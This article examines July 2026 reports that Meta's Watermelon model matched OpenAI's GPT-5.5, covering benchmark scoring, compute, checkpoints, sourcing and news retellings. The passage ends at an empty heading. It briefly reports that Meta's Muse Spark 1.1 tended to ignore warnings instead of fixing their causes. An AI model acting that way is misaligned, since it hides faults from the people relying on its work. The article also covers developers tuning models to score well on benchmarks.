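# The July 2026 reports that Meta's Watermelon model matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5

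## The companies, the models and the terms

On 2 July 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of artificial intelligence, reportedly told employees that an unreleased model code-named Watermelon had caught up with GPT-5.5, a model from Meta's rival OpenAI, on closely followed tests. The published accounts of his remarks contain no test names or scores. Meta released the model on 12 October 2026 as Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, so anyone can now compare the July claim with published results.

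Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Both companies build large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. Meta's first Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, did not build his career in AI research. According to his official Meta profile, *Alexandr Wang*, he founded Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with training data, in 2016 as a 19-year-old student at MIT, and joined Meta in June 2025. Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026) presents his appointment as a bet that an outsider's urgency would succeed where Meta's established AI organisation had struggled.

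His division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, builds the Muse models. "Superintelligence" here means AI that can do tasks as well as people or better, which the division aims to build but has not released. The next model's success also mattered a good deal to Wang. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) recounts a podcast in which Wang recalled a warning from Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, at the end of 2025 that "this model has to work."

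### The models in order

The code names and version numbers are easy to mix up, and two of the entries below are included mainly so that readers don't mistake them for the models in the claim.

- April 2025: Meta released Llama 4, its last family of models before it reorganised its AI work. The family included Maverick, which anyone could download, and the larger Behemoth, which Meta was still training.
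- 8 April 2026: Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs. Its internal code name was Avocado, as Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* reported.
- 23 April 2026: OpenAI released GPT-5.5.
- 26 June 2026: OpenAI opened its successor, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved companies.
- 2 July 2026: Watermelon was still in training when Wang spoke about it. Sunil (2026), in *Meta AI chief says ‘Watermelon’ model has caught up to GPT-5.5*, quotes him calling it "our next model after Avocado".
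- 9 July 2026: Meta released Muse Spark 1.1. Weiss (2026), in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*, reported Meta's claim that it surpassed earlier products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This was an update of Avocado, and its scores are no evidence about Watermelon.
- 12 October 2026: Meta released Watermelon in two versions, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Full is the more capable of the two, according to Fried (2026), in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*.

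Meta also launched a personal assistant app called simply Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026, before Muse Wonder existed as a product.

### Llama 4 and the rebuilt laboratory

Llama 4 disappointed people partly because of how Meta had presented its scores. An experimental version of Maverick took second place on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people vote between two models' answers. Meta had optimised that version for conversation, and it was not the one available to the public, according to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. The Decoder (2025) reported that the standard Maverick ranked 32nd, though the gaps between models were often marginal. LMArena, which runs the ranking, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had submitted a customised model. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first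 AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, writes that Meta later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its benchmark scores. Critics also alleged that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the benchmarks themselves, which Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, flatly denied, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called Wang for advice that month. Two days later Wang sent him a long memo that, according to Witman, recommended having a small group of very strong researchers and being willing to start from scratch. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired Wang. On 30 June Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs in a memo to employees, reported in Bloomberg Law's *Zuckerberg Debuts Meta ‘Superintelligence’ Group, More Hires* (2025). The division included the Llama teams, the product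 teams, Meta's older research group, FAIR, and a new unit for the next generation of models, according to Fortune (2025). Its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, came from OpenAI, where he had worked on the original ChatGPT.

Meta had already published a Llama 4 score from a different version of the model than the one it released to the public. In July, one of its executives described scores that nobody outside the company could see. Wang had not yet joined Meta when it released Llama 4. The episode is a reason to ask which version of Watermelon the company tested, but it is not proof that the July claim was false.

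### How a benchmark turns answers into a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare models. GPQA Diamond, for example, has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written for people who have or nearly have a doctorate in the subject. A far easier question in the same format would be "A radioactive isotope has a half-life of six hours. What fraction of a sample remains after 24 hours?", with the options (A) 1/4, (B) 1/8, (C) 1/16 and (D) 1/32.

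Twenty-four hours is four half-lives, which leaves a sixteenth of the original amount, so the correct answer is C. A model may write out pages of reasoning first, but the scoring program compares only its final letter with the answer key. C gets one point and any other letter gets none. The score is the number of points divided by the number of questions, so 185 right answers out of 198 is 93.4%, and 186 is 93.9%.

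OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gives GPT-5.5's score as 93.6%. No whole number of right answers produces that figure, so OpenAI presumably averaged several runs, since a model can answer the same question differently each time. The previous model, GPT-5.4, scored 92.8%, a difference of fewer than two questions.

This test alone probably can't show whether the difference between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 is real. If we treat the 198 questions as a sample of all those the test's writers might have set, the standard error of a 93.6% score is the square root of 0.936 × 0.064 / 198, or about 1.7 percentage points. Two models are at parity if they score the same on a stated benchmark within the margin of error, and by that standard GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 are at parity on GPQA Diamond. Muse Spark scored 89.5%, about eight questions behind GPT-5.5, which suggests a real difference but not a large one.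 So if Wang had this benchmark in mind, Watermelon needed to improve only slightly on its predecessor, Muse Spark, to match GPT-5.5. Matching GPT-5.5 would have meant much more on a harder benchmark, where the best models still fail half the tasks.

### What lies behind a score

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Engineers usually count it in arithmetic operations. More compute tends to produce a better model, but how much better depends on the training methods. In *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta reports that its new training methods reach the same capabilities as Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. To get that estimate, Meta's researchers trained a series of small models, fitted a curve to the results and compared how much compute each method needed to reach a given level of performance. Two models can therefore use equal compute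 and perform quite differently. Wang's reported remark that Watermelon used ten times as much compute as Avocado doesn't show how well Watermelon performs.

Developers also save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, which they can test like a finished model. In April 2025, Meta advertised Behemoth's results on science and mathematics tests while, in Al-Dahle's words as Willison quotes them, the model "is still training". The outside evaluator Apollo Research examined what Meta described as a "near-launch checkpoint" of Muse Spark. Since Watermelon was in training on 2 July, any score Wang had seen came from a checkpoint. The version Meta released in October came three months later and may well have been better, so a good result in October does not establish that the July checkpoint had reached the same level.

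The effort setting controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers. OpenAI ran the published GPT-5.5 tests at the "xhigh" setting, in a research environment whose output it says may differ slightly from ChatGPT's. Extra reasoning usually raises the score, and it always costs money. OpenAI announced a price of $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.5, where a token is a word or part of one. At that price, 1,000 tokens of reasoning cost three cents and 10,000 cost thirty. A comparison between one model at high effort and another at low effort therefore partly measures how much was spent on reasoning.

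It also matters whether a score is self-reported by the model's developer or measured independently by someone else. *Life After Llama* says that Meta reported a score of 58% for Muse Spark on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, while the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 39.9%. Both numbers can be correct, because Meta's figure came from "contemplating" mode, in which several copies of the model work on a problem in parallel, and Artificial Analysis used the ordinary "thinking" mode. Independent figures are not always lower. Artificial Analysis measured GPT-5.4 at 41.6% on the same exam, slightly above the 39.8% that OpenAI reports for the model without tools such as web search.

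Artificial Analysis also publishes an Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several benchmarks (ten in April 2026). That month, Muse Spark scored 52 and GPT-5.4 scored 57. The firm sometimes changes which benchmarks it includes, so scores from different versions of the index may not be comparable.

### Three meanings of "caught up"

The narrowest meaning is that two models get equal scores on chosen tests. This is closest to what Wang reportedly said, but the result depends heavily on who chooses the tests, so readers cannot judge a claim of parity without knowing which benchmarks were used. In April 2026, Meta's own measurements put Muse Spark ahead of GPT-5.4 by 42.8% to 40.1% on HealthBench Hard, a test of answers to medical questions. Muse Spark also led by 86.4% to 82.8% on a test of reading charts. Meta could have accurately cited these two results to claim that it had caught up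 with OpenAI, even though Muse Spark scored 47 to GPT-5.4's 57 on Artificial Analysis's index of coding tests. Instead, Meta acknowledged the gap in coding, and an executive told Axios that the model did not set a new state of the art.

People who pay for a model usually care whether it is equally useful in their work, for example whether it can fix a fault in a large program or draft a contract without somebody having to redo the job. Benchmarks are at best a rough guide to this, because developers know which tests the public follows and can train models for the skills they test. Meta's own release announcement, *Muse Wonder* (2026), concedes that "two models often have similar benchmark scores" while one of them copes with a much wider range of unfamiliar tasks. The remark served Meta's interests, because Meta was arguing that its new model generalises well, but it applies just as much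 to a claim of equal scores made in July.

"Caught up" can also mean that a company has matched its rival's newest model. The phrase soon appeared in headlines with this meaning. The headline of *Uppgifter*, a Swedish news article (Stenlund, 2026), says that Meta had caught up with OpenAI in the AI race, while the text says that Watermelon is level with GPT-5.5 on several leading tests. These claims differ because OpenAI keeps releasing new models. GPT-5.5 came six weeks after GPT-5.4, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates* (Goldman, 2026). Six days before Wang spoke, OpenAI gave around 20 companies access to GPT-5.6, according to *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (Axios, 2026).

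The next day, *Meta“算力过剩”疑云背后* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻, concluded that if Wang was right, Meta had caught up with OpenAI's second-newest flagship. But hardly anyone could use the newest one, because OpenAI had limited the preview at the US government's request. For most customers, GPT-5.5 was still the best model OpenAI sold. Watermelon itself did not go on sale until more than three months later.

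## What Wang reportedly told employees

Wang made the claim at a town hall for Meta employees on Thursday 2 July 2026. Business Insider broke the story, citing unnamed sources, and outlets in several countries relayed it the next day. The Taiwanese report *Meta 祕密武器「西瓜」曝光，性能可媲美 OpenAI 旗艦模型 GPT-5.5* (TechNews, 2026) gives the same date for the meeting.

### The quoted words and the paraphrase

Two sentences have been published as direct quotes from Wang. Sunil quotes him as saying that "Watermelon, our next model after Avocado, is currently in training" and that "Watermelon uses an order of magnitude more compute than Avocado" (a factor of ten). Neither sentence mentions OpenAI, GPT-5.5 or a benchmark.

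The headline claim is a paraphrase. Sunil writes that Watermelon "has caught up with" GPT-5.5, and the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家) writes in *汪滔：Meta下一代AI模型“西瓜”已追上GPT-5.5* (2026) that it has drawn level on closely watched benchmarks. Neither quotes Wang saying so. He may have said "we've caught up", or "we're about level on most of the tests we track", or something vaguer. With the second wording, he would have been conceding that Watermelon still trailed on some tests. The people who described the speech to a reporter, or the reporter who condensed their account, could easily have dropped a qualifier like "most" or "about".

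According to IT之家, two people familiar with the matter described the claim about GPT-5.5, and one person supplied the quoted sentences. 华尔街见闻 also cites two sources for the claim. It is unclear whether the person who supplied the quotations was one of those two, so Business Insider had either two or three sources.

Two people's accounts make it likely that Wang said something close to what they described. They provide very little evidence that he was right about the test results, because as far as anyone has reported, both people were repeating what he told the meeting.

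Meta declined to comment, and OpenAI did not respond. Meta's refusal is weak evidence for or against the report, because the company also declined that day to comment on remarks by Zuckerberg that Reuters had heard on a recording.

### The missing details

None of these accounts names a benchmark, but it's less clear whether Wang left the names out. The Decoder writes that he cited benchmarks he "didn't specify", while SiliconANGLE's *Meta to release new AI model with advanced coding capabilities ‘soon’* (2026) says only that Business Insider's sources didn't name them. Wang could have shown employees a full chart of scores that never leaked.

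The names of the benchmarks matter because a slightly weaker model will match a stronger one on some tests by luck. Suppose Watermelon was a little worse than GPT-5.5 overall and had a one-in-five chance of matching or beating it on any single benchmark. Over ten independent benchmarks, the chance of doing so at least once is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, and the chance of doing so on three or more is about 32%. These figures are rough because real benchmarks overlap in what they test, but they show how easily a company could truthfully say that a weaker model had caught up on "several" tests. "Closely followed" narrows the field somewhat, since it suggests benchmarks that people outside Meta also watch, but there are dozens of those.

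Several other details are missing:

- **The scores.** Without them, nobody can tell whether Watermelon was ahead, level within the margin of error, or a few points behind and rounded up.
- **The checkpoint.** Wang is not reported to have said when Meta saved the version it tested, or whether that version had been through post-training, the later phase in which developers refine a model for particular tasks.
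- **The effort setting.** SiliconANGLE notes that in Meta's own tests Muse Spark scored 8% higher on Humanity's Last Exam with contemplating mode switched on. A similar boost for Watermelon could have closed a real gap with GPT-5.5.
- **The version of GPT-5.5.** Meta could have used OpenAI's published scores or run GPT-5.5 itself at a cheaper setting that would have been easier to match.
- **The tester.** Meta's own staff most likely ran the tests, since the model was unreleased. An outside evaluator is possible, because Apollo Research had early access to Muse Spark.

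The July claim can't be tested as it stands. Outsiders could have checked a claim like this invented one: "Last week's checkpoint scored 93% on GPQA Diamond at its highest effort setting, averaged over five runs, against OpenAI's published 93.6%." Wang could have said something similar in ten seconds, but he may have had good reasons to keep such details from a large meeting that was likely to leak, and a town hall isn't suited to explaining test methods.

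### Zuckerberg's remarks at the same meeting

Zuckerberg's remarks are much better sourced, because Reuters journalists heard a recording. Their article, which The Jerusalem Post ran as *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected*, is about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. Zuckerberg told employees that the "trajectory of the agentic development" over at least the previous four months "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected".

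Zuckerberg was explaining why a reorganisation had gone badly. In May, Meta laid off about 10% of its workforce and moved roughly 7,000 employees to teams focused on AI. He said that when executives started planning this in January and February, his top people worried that Meta would not adapt fast enough, and they were "super optimistic" about tools such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. He said the company's bets on the new structure "haven't come to fruition yet", and that he expected more significant benefits from its AI investments within three to six months.

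In *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta's agentic AI efforts aren't progressing as fast*, Wheatley (2026) contrasts this with January, when Zuckerberg promised investors new models and products over the coming months and singled out agents that would help people shop. Wheatley writes that Facebook and Instagram had no shopping agents by July.

Wang's message to the same meeting was more cheerful than Zuckerberg's, and 华尔街见闻 describes it as the complete opposite, but the two men were talking about different things. Zuckerberg was comparing the progress of agents with what Meta had expected, while Wang was comparing one unreleased model with one of OpenAI's. Suppose Meta had expected agents to go from finishing 30% of office tasks in March to 60% in June, and they had reached only 40%. Zuckerberg would have been right to be disappointed, even if Watermelon had equalled GPT-5.5 on a science exam that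 same week.

Wang tried to reconcile them by writing on X that Zuckerberg had been talking about the whole industry, not Meta's efforts in particular, according to The Decoder, which calls this damage control. His explanation is somewhat plausible, since the one tool that Reuters quotes Zuckerberg naming belongs to Anthropic, and rivals would have been easier to catch if agents everywhere had improved more slowly than expected. But Wang had an obvious interest in that reading, and Zuckerberg's comment about bets that had not paid off was plainly about Meta.

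The statements would be harder to reconcile if Wang's unnamed benchmarks mainly tested agents. In that case Meta would have had a model in training that matched one of the best agents on sale, and one might expect Zuckerberg to mention it when explaining why agents had disappointed him. The Reuters article doesn't mention Watermelon, but that is weak evidence, because Zuckerberg may have discussed the model in remarks Reuters left out, and an unfinished model could not yet have helped employees with their work. The two accounts are therefore compatible, but Zuckerberg's reported remarks don't support the claim about GPT-5.5.

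Zuckerberg had forecast that Meta's spending would bring benefits in three to six months, between early October 2026 and early January 2027. He may well have had Muse Wonder in mind, which came out on 12 October and which 爱范儿's *小扎发布神秘西瓜模型，跑分媲美Opus 5.5，口碑却一言难尽* (2026) identifies as Watermelon. However, releasing a model is only a step towards those benefits.

### What Wang said in public

Wang's posts on X are the only statements he published under his own name that day. In them, he defended Zuckerberg's remarks and announced that an update to Muse Spark was coming soon, with large improvements in coding and agentic tasks. A user asked when Meta would have a coding model comparable to Claude Opus, then Anthropic's leading model for coding. Wang replied "Pretty soon" and added that people would like what Meta was preparing.

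SiliconANGLE dates the announcement to 3 July, and Sunil dates it to Thursday, 2 July. Sunil is probably right, at least by California time, because IT之家 published its account of the posts at 13:07 on 3 July in China, which was 22:07 on 2 July at Meta's headquarters.

As these outlets describe them, none of the posts mentions Watermelon or GPT-5.5. The promised update was Muse Spark 1.1, which came out a week later. So the posts don't confirm the leak, although readers who saw both stories on the same day could easily have thought they did.

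They do show how Wang talked about Meta's position in public. According to Sunil, he presented the update as a way to narrow the gap with rival models, conceding that Meta was behind. This doesn't contradict what he reportedly told employees, because he was talking about the model Meta already had on the market. His answer about Claude Opus doesn't contradict it either. By SiliconANGLE's figures, Claude Opus 4.8 was about ten points ahead of GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, so a model could match GPT-5.5 there and still be well behind Anthropic's.

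### How far to trust a leader's remark to his own staff

Wang had good reasons to give his audience encouraging news. He was speaking about two months after the layoffs, and Reuters reported that the changes had raised concerns about morale. He was also under pressure. A month before he spoke, Ars Technica, drawing on interviews with current and former employees and Wang's associates, had described him as beginning to get results while facing criticism over his lack of experience and dealing with Meta's internal politics.

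The report that Meta's next model had caught up with OpenAI's also made the company's spending on computing capacity look better to outsiders. The day before the meeting, Bloomberg reported that Meta was considering selling computing capacity to other businesses, which set off a debate among investors about whether it had bought more than it needed. 华尔街见闻 reports that Meta's shares rose 8.8% on the Bloomberg report and fell 4.9% on the Thursday. There is no evidence that Meta arranged the leak, and the informants' motives are unknown.

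On the other hand, Wang was in a position to know how Watermelon performed. He ran the division that was training it, and his audience included the researchers who had built it and could check his claim against its scores. He also knew that Meta meant to release the model and that outsiders would then test it. His job was to restore Meta's reputation after Llama 4, so it would have been foolish to invent a result that those tests would disprove within months.

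These checks are better at catching made-up results than selective reporting. For example, if Watermelon matched GPT-5.5 on four benchmarks and trailed on six, a researcher who heard Wang say that it had "caught up on closely followed benchmarks" might have found him a bit generous, but probably would not have called it a lie.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Wang would have made his remark with a probability of 90% if Watermelon matched GPT-5.5 across the board, 60% if it matched it on only a handful of tests, and 5% if it was far behind on all of them. Hearing the remark then multiplies the odds of broad parity over "far behind" by 18 (0.9 / 0.05), but the odds of broad parity over a handful of matches by only 1.5 (0.9 / 0.6). Someone choosing between those last two, who had thought them equally likely, would move from 50% to 60% on broad parity. The exact figures are open to argument,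 but with any plausible choice the remark is good evidence that Watermelon was competitive and poor evidence that it was GPT-5.5's equal in general.

### How earlier leaks about Avocado turned out

People inside Meta had also leaked assessments of Avocado before its release as Muse Spark, and these can be compared with the finished model. PYMNTS's *Meta’s Avocado Delay Puts $135 Billion AI Bet Under Scrutiny* dates the two main leaks to 4 February and 12 March 2026.

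The February leak was a favourable memo about Avocado by Megan Fu, a product manager at Meta Superintelligence Labs. The Information obtained it, and The Decoder's *Meta's internal memo signals AI comeback after rocky year* summarises it. Avocado had just finished pretraining, the first and longest phase, in which a model learns general patterns from huge amounts of data. Fu wrote that it beat the best freely available models at the same stage, and that in knowledge, visual perception and languages other than English it could already compete with leading models that had also been through post-training. She also wrote that it was ten times as compute-efficient as Llama 4 Maverick and a hundred times as compute-efficient as Behemoth.

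Five weeks later, the New York Times reported, citing three people, that Avocado had fallen short of the leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in internal tests of reasoning, programming and writing, according to The Decoder's *Meta delays its next AI model Avocado after internal tests*. Meta had postponed the release from March to at least May, and its leaders had discussed licensing Google's Gemini in the meantime. Two of the three people said Avocado performed better than Gemini 2.5 but worse than Gemini 3.0, according to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *Meta Delays Rollout of New AI Model After Performance Concerns*. Reuters' own source later said the same. The New York Times also reported that Meta was already planning a model called Watermelon, less than four months before Wang said that Watermelon had caught up with GPT-5.5.

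In reply, a Meta spokesperson told Reuters that the company's next model "will be good, but more importantly, show the rapid trajectory we're on", in a statement that The American Bazaar reproduced.

Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April, more than three weeks before the earliest date given by the sources in the March leak, so either the leaked date was wrong or Meta changed its plans. Peers, in *Meta Tries to Light a Fire in AI Market*, called the release good news in light of the reported delay. The leak was more accurate about quality, since Muse Spark did trail its rivals in coding. Meta explained this by describing the model as "small and fast by design", a first step to test its methods before it built larger ones (Fortune, 2026). That may be true, but it doesn't explain why executives had been disappointed enough to consider licensing a competitor's model.

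The claims in Fu's memo also held up. Meta publicly repeated the comparison with Maverick in April, although this was the company's own estimate again, not independent confirmation. Muse Spark also proved strong at some visual tasks, such as reading charts. At least in The Decoder's summary, the memo did not mention programming, where the model was weakest.

The memo is a closer precedent for Wang's remark than the March leak. Like the remark, it was a Meta insider's favourable account of an unfinished model, given to colleagues and then passed to the press. The March leak had different strengths, since it went against the company's interest and two news organisations had sources for it. Fu named the areas in which Avocado did well, so a careful reader in February could have noticed that coding was missing. Wang's reported claim included no such list. One memo is a very small track record,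 though, and it would be unfair to assume that Wang made the same omission.

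## How news outlets retold the claim

Within three days of the town hall, news outlets reported in English, Chinese, Swedish and Ukrainian that Meta had caught up with GPT-5.5, or nearly had. All of this coverage appears to come from one Business Insider story, so it adds almost no evidence about Watermelon. But small changes of wording between articles turned one vague claim into several different ones.

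### One report behind the headlines

In *Alexandr Wang said Meta's model currently in training, codenamed Watermelon, matches GPT-5.5*, the technology news aggregator Techmeme reproduces Business Insider's opening words: "Meta is making significant progress in the AI model race". IT之家, TechNews, Stenlund and Sunil all open with the same point, in three languages. They published within twelve hours of one another, which left little time to find another source inside Meta. Stenlund and Sunil both credit Business Insider by name and add no benchmark, score or source of their own. InternetUA took *Meta готує нову ШІ-модель Watermelon* (2026) from another Ukrainian site, which had relied on Business Insider.

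Suppose a report that Meta had reached parity is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Six independent reports would multiply the odds in favour of the claim by 3⁶, or 729. Six articles based on one report would multiply the odds by only three, because the other five outlets would have repeated the story whether or not it was right.

Repetition by news outlets adds little evidence that the claim was true. Wide coverage might have pushed Meta to correct a mistake, but companies seldom hurry to correct mistakes that make them look good, and this story made Meta look good.

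PULSE's *Meta is finally catching up to OpenAI, its AI leader says* (2026) takes its title from Business Insider's headline and groups it with headlines from Futu, Crypto Briefing and Let's Data Science. PULSE tracks how fast stories spread, so it makes sense for it to count outlets. But all four headlines rest on Business Insider's report, so they don't independently confirm the claim.

### What the outlets kept, dropped and added

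Business Insider used "catching up" in its headline, which can describe a company that is still behind. Futu wrote in its headline that Meta claims "to have caught up with OpenAI in the AI model race", which suggests that Meta as a whole is no longer behind. The stronger wording probably comes from the body of Business Insider's article, since IT之家 and 华尔街见闻 both write that Watermelon "has caught up" and credit the same two sources.

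| Outlet or writer | How far Watermelon had got | Kept, dropped or added |
|---|---|---|
| Techmeme | "Matches GPT-5.5" | Kept the unnamed sources and the fact that the model was in training; dropped the benchmarks |
| IT之家 | Has caught up on closely watched benchmarks | Kept the two sources, but put the claim in Wang's mouth in the headline |
| TechNews | Comparable to GPT-5.5 (headline); has caught up (opening) | Kept the unnamed sources in the opening; added "secret weapon" |
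| 华尔街见闻 | Has caught up on benchmarks | Kept the two sources and "in training"; dropped "closely watched" |
| Stenlund | Level on several leading tests | Kept the credit to Business Insider; added a note that the tests are unidentified |
| Sunil | Has caught up | Kept the credit and "in training"; dropped the benchmarks |
| InternetUA | Has almost caught up | Kept the credit and noted that the results are undisclosed; added "almost" |

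Leaving out the benchmarks changes the claim most. The omission is understandable in Techmeme's one-line summary, but Sunil wrote a whole article without mentioning a test. A manager reading it to choose software for an office could reasonably conclude that Watermelon was as good as GPT-5.5 at office work, which nobody had reported Wang as saying.

IT之家's headline consists of Wang's name, a colon and the statement that Watermelon has caught up with GPT-5.5. Chinese headlines use this form to introduce what a person said, so the claim reads like Wang's own statement, although it was a paraphrase from two unnamed people.

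The opening sentences also differ in attribution. Business Insider, IT之家 and Sunil attribute the claim of "significant progress" to Wang, while TechNews and Stenlund state as fact that Meta has moved forward. Stenlund signals doubt in his next sentence with the Swedish verb "ska", which journalists use for things they have heard but not confirmed. His headline also starts with "Uppgifter", roughly "Reports say".

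InternetUA's "almost" is the only change that weakens the claim. The writer may have been cautious, or may have translated "catching up" literally. Either way, the word isn't evidence that Watermelon trailed GPT-5.5, because InternetUA had no more access to the scores than anyone else. The article also reduces Wang's "order of magnitude" more compute to "considerably more".

Some outlets got a few checkable details wrong within a day. Sunil writes that Zuckerberg discussed the layoffs "in an interview with Reuters", but Reuters' journalists had listened to a recording of the meeting. 华尔街见闻 reports that neither Meta nor OpenAI had responded, although Meta had declined to comment. These errors are harmless, but they happened even though the original reporting was clear. No recording of Wang's remark about GPT-5.5 has been published, so a similar error in reports of it would be much harder to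 catch.

### "Closely followed" and "internal" benchmarks

Some outlets described the tests as "internal benchmarks" rather than "closely followed benchmarks". If the tests were internal, the claim would be much harder to check.

OpenAI had already published GPT-5.5's scores on closely followed benchmarks such as GPQA Diamond, so Meta needed to run only Watermelon on them, and outsiders could repeat the test once the model was on sale. An internal benchmark usually means one that a company's own staff write and keep private. If Meta used one, it would also have had to test GPT-5.5 itself, choosing the model's effort setting and instructions, and nobody outside could have repeated the comparison.

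Private tests can also favour their owner's model without anyone cheating. In *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026) explain that developers now train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a whole task, such as fixing a fault in a program, and a checker rewards it if the result is right. They write that a good benchmark and a good training environment are "roughly equivalent", since both need realistic tasks and a reliable way to grade them. They also report that Meta announced a new organisation in late May, in which about 3,000 engineers would produce such tasks full-time.

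For example, some of these engineers might write 2,000 tasks based on faults in Meta's own software, and Meta might train Watermelon on 1,800 of them and keep 200 for testing. The test tasks would be new to both models, but only Watermelon would have been trained on the 1,800 similar ones. If both models then scored 60%, Watermelon would have caught up at repairing Meta's software but could still be well behind at repairing other companies' software.

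Private tests have advantages. Their questions don't circulate on the internet, so a model is less likely to have memorised the answers, and a company gains little publicity from doing well on a little-known test. The internal tests of Avocado that leaked in March showed its weakness in programming fairly accurately.

The word "internal" was probably first used for the meeting and only later for the tests. Stenlund applies it to the staff meeting and to Meta's assessment, but describes the benchmarks as established. On this reading, Meta's staff ran well-known public tests in-house, which fits "closely followed" better than private tests would. At least some of the benchmarks Wang had in mind should then appear among the published results for Muse Wonder.

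### Realtid on what was at stake

Stenlund's article for the Swedish business site Realtid is one of the more careful retellings. He puts the claim in the context of Meta's heavy investment in AI after early disappointments. He writes that reviewers liked Muse Spark but still placed it behind the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that Meta had struggled to persuade developers and business customers that its models belonged in the top tier. He concludes that, if the internal assessment is right, it is an important breakthrough for the company's AI strategy.

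Sunil attaches the same condition to a safer, more modest conclusion, that the news "might mark the clearest sign yet" of Meta's investment paying off. Matching GPT-5.5 about a year after Meta rebuilt its laboratory would have been a considerable achievement for the researchers, and "breakthrough" is a fair word for it. But the commercial problem Stenlund describes was persuading customers. Muse Spark's good reviews had not solved it, and equal scores on a few tests probably wouldn't have either.

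### Reactions from analysts and commentators

Stenlund, Sunil and InternetUA quote no outside researcher on whether the claim was plausible. Kan and fellow analysts published a detailed assessment on 9 July, a week after the town hall. They thought a leading model requires data, talent and compute, and that Meta was the only large cloud-scale company or new laboratory on track to be world class in all three. But "even in the bull case", they did not expect Meta to match Anthropic or OpenAI until the end of the year.

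This forecast is compatible with Wang's reported claim, which compared Watermelon with a single model from April. Kan and colleagues compare Meta with two companies that had since produced stronger models. They also give little weight to benchmark scores alone, dismissing Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash as "benchmaxxed", meaning tuned by its developer to score well on tests, and saying it does far worse than GPT-5.5 in real work.

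The analysts had also briefly tried Muse Spark 1.1, the update to Avocado, before its release. They judged it roughly on par with Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6 as a general agent. Some of their engineers noticed that it tended to ignore warnings instead of fixing their causes, and the firm did not plan to move any of its work to the model. These impressions are of Watermelon's predecessor, but they suggest how far Watermelon had to improve on what Meta was selling in July.

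The analysts were optimistic because they thought "the slope, not the intercept" matters, meaning that Meta's rate of improvement is more important than its current position. But the released models did not yet show rapid improvement. By the analysts' own account, Muse Spark trailed two freely available Chinese models on most benchmarks, whereas some of Meta's Llama 3 models had led the freely available field when they came out. The analysts therefore based their forecast mostly on the resources Meta was committing: engineers writing training tasks, expensive researchers and new data centres. They said they would become less optimistic if Meta sold its compute on a long contract it could not exit, broke up the task-writing organisation or let its top researchers leave.

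Journalists were less enthusiastic about Muse Spark 1.1, which came out the same day. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta did not say how the update compared with the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that it trailed them on one coding benchmark. The article also mentioned accusations that Meta had manipulated Llama 4's test results. After those accusations, some people were bound to distrust results from unnamed benchmarks.

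Eight weeks after the leak, Siegler (2026), in *Meta’s Complicated AI Context*, praised how quickly Meta had returned to somewhere "near" the frontier, but still asked whether Watermelon could close the remaining gap. He thought it mattered more whether Meta could build an AI product that people wanted to use. He was sceptical, because the company had lately had trouble building popular products when it could not buy them.

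### The share price

The leak reached investors while they were arguing about Meta's plan to sell computing capacity. According to 华尔街见闻, optimists saw a new source of income, and pessimists suspected that Meta's models were disappointing and that it was giving up on frontier AI. Wang's remark was relevant to the pessimists' view, since a company that had just matched GPT-5.5 would have less reason to give up. In a 3 July note that 华尔街见闻 summarises, SemiAnalysis rejected the pessimists' conclusion on other grounds, arguing that renting out capacity did not imply a surplus and that Meta's purchases would speed up.

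Meta's shares fell to $582.90 on the day of the town hall, according to *Meta Platforms (NASDAQ:META) Trading Down 4.9%* (Williams, 2026). Good news about Watermelon is unlikely to have caused the fall. Technology investors had other worries that day, and the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks 30 chip companies, lost 5.44%, with every company in it down.

American markets were closed on Friday 3 July for the Independence Day holiday, so Monday was the first full trading day after the report. Meta's shares rose about 3% that day, to $600.29. *Meta Platforms (NASDAQ:META) Trading Up 3%* (Williams, 2026) lists news affecting the company, including the possible cloud business, the growth of Threads and new limits on its engineers' use of Claude and OpenAI's Codex, but the list does not include Watermelon. Some investors may still have bought shares because of the leak, but the rise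 was small compared with the previous week's swings, and neither Williams nor 华尔街见闻 attributes any price movement to Wang's claim.

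## What matching GPT-5.5 would require

OpenAI published more than thirty test results for GPT-5.5 when it released the model. Nobody has reported which benchmarks Wang meant, so any of these scores could be one that Watermelon had to match. Muse Spark, Meta's previous model, already matched GPT-5.5 on some tests but scored about half as much, or less, on others.

### GPT-5.5's published scores

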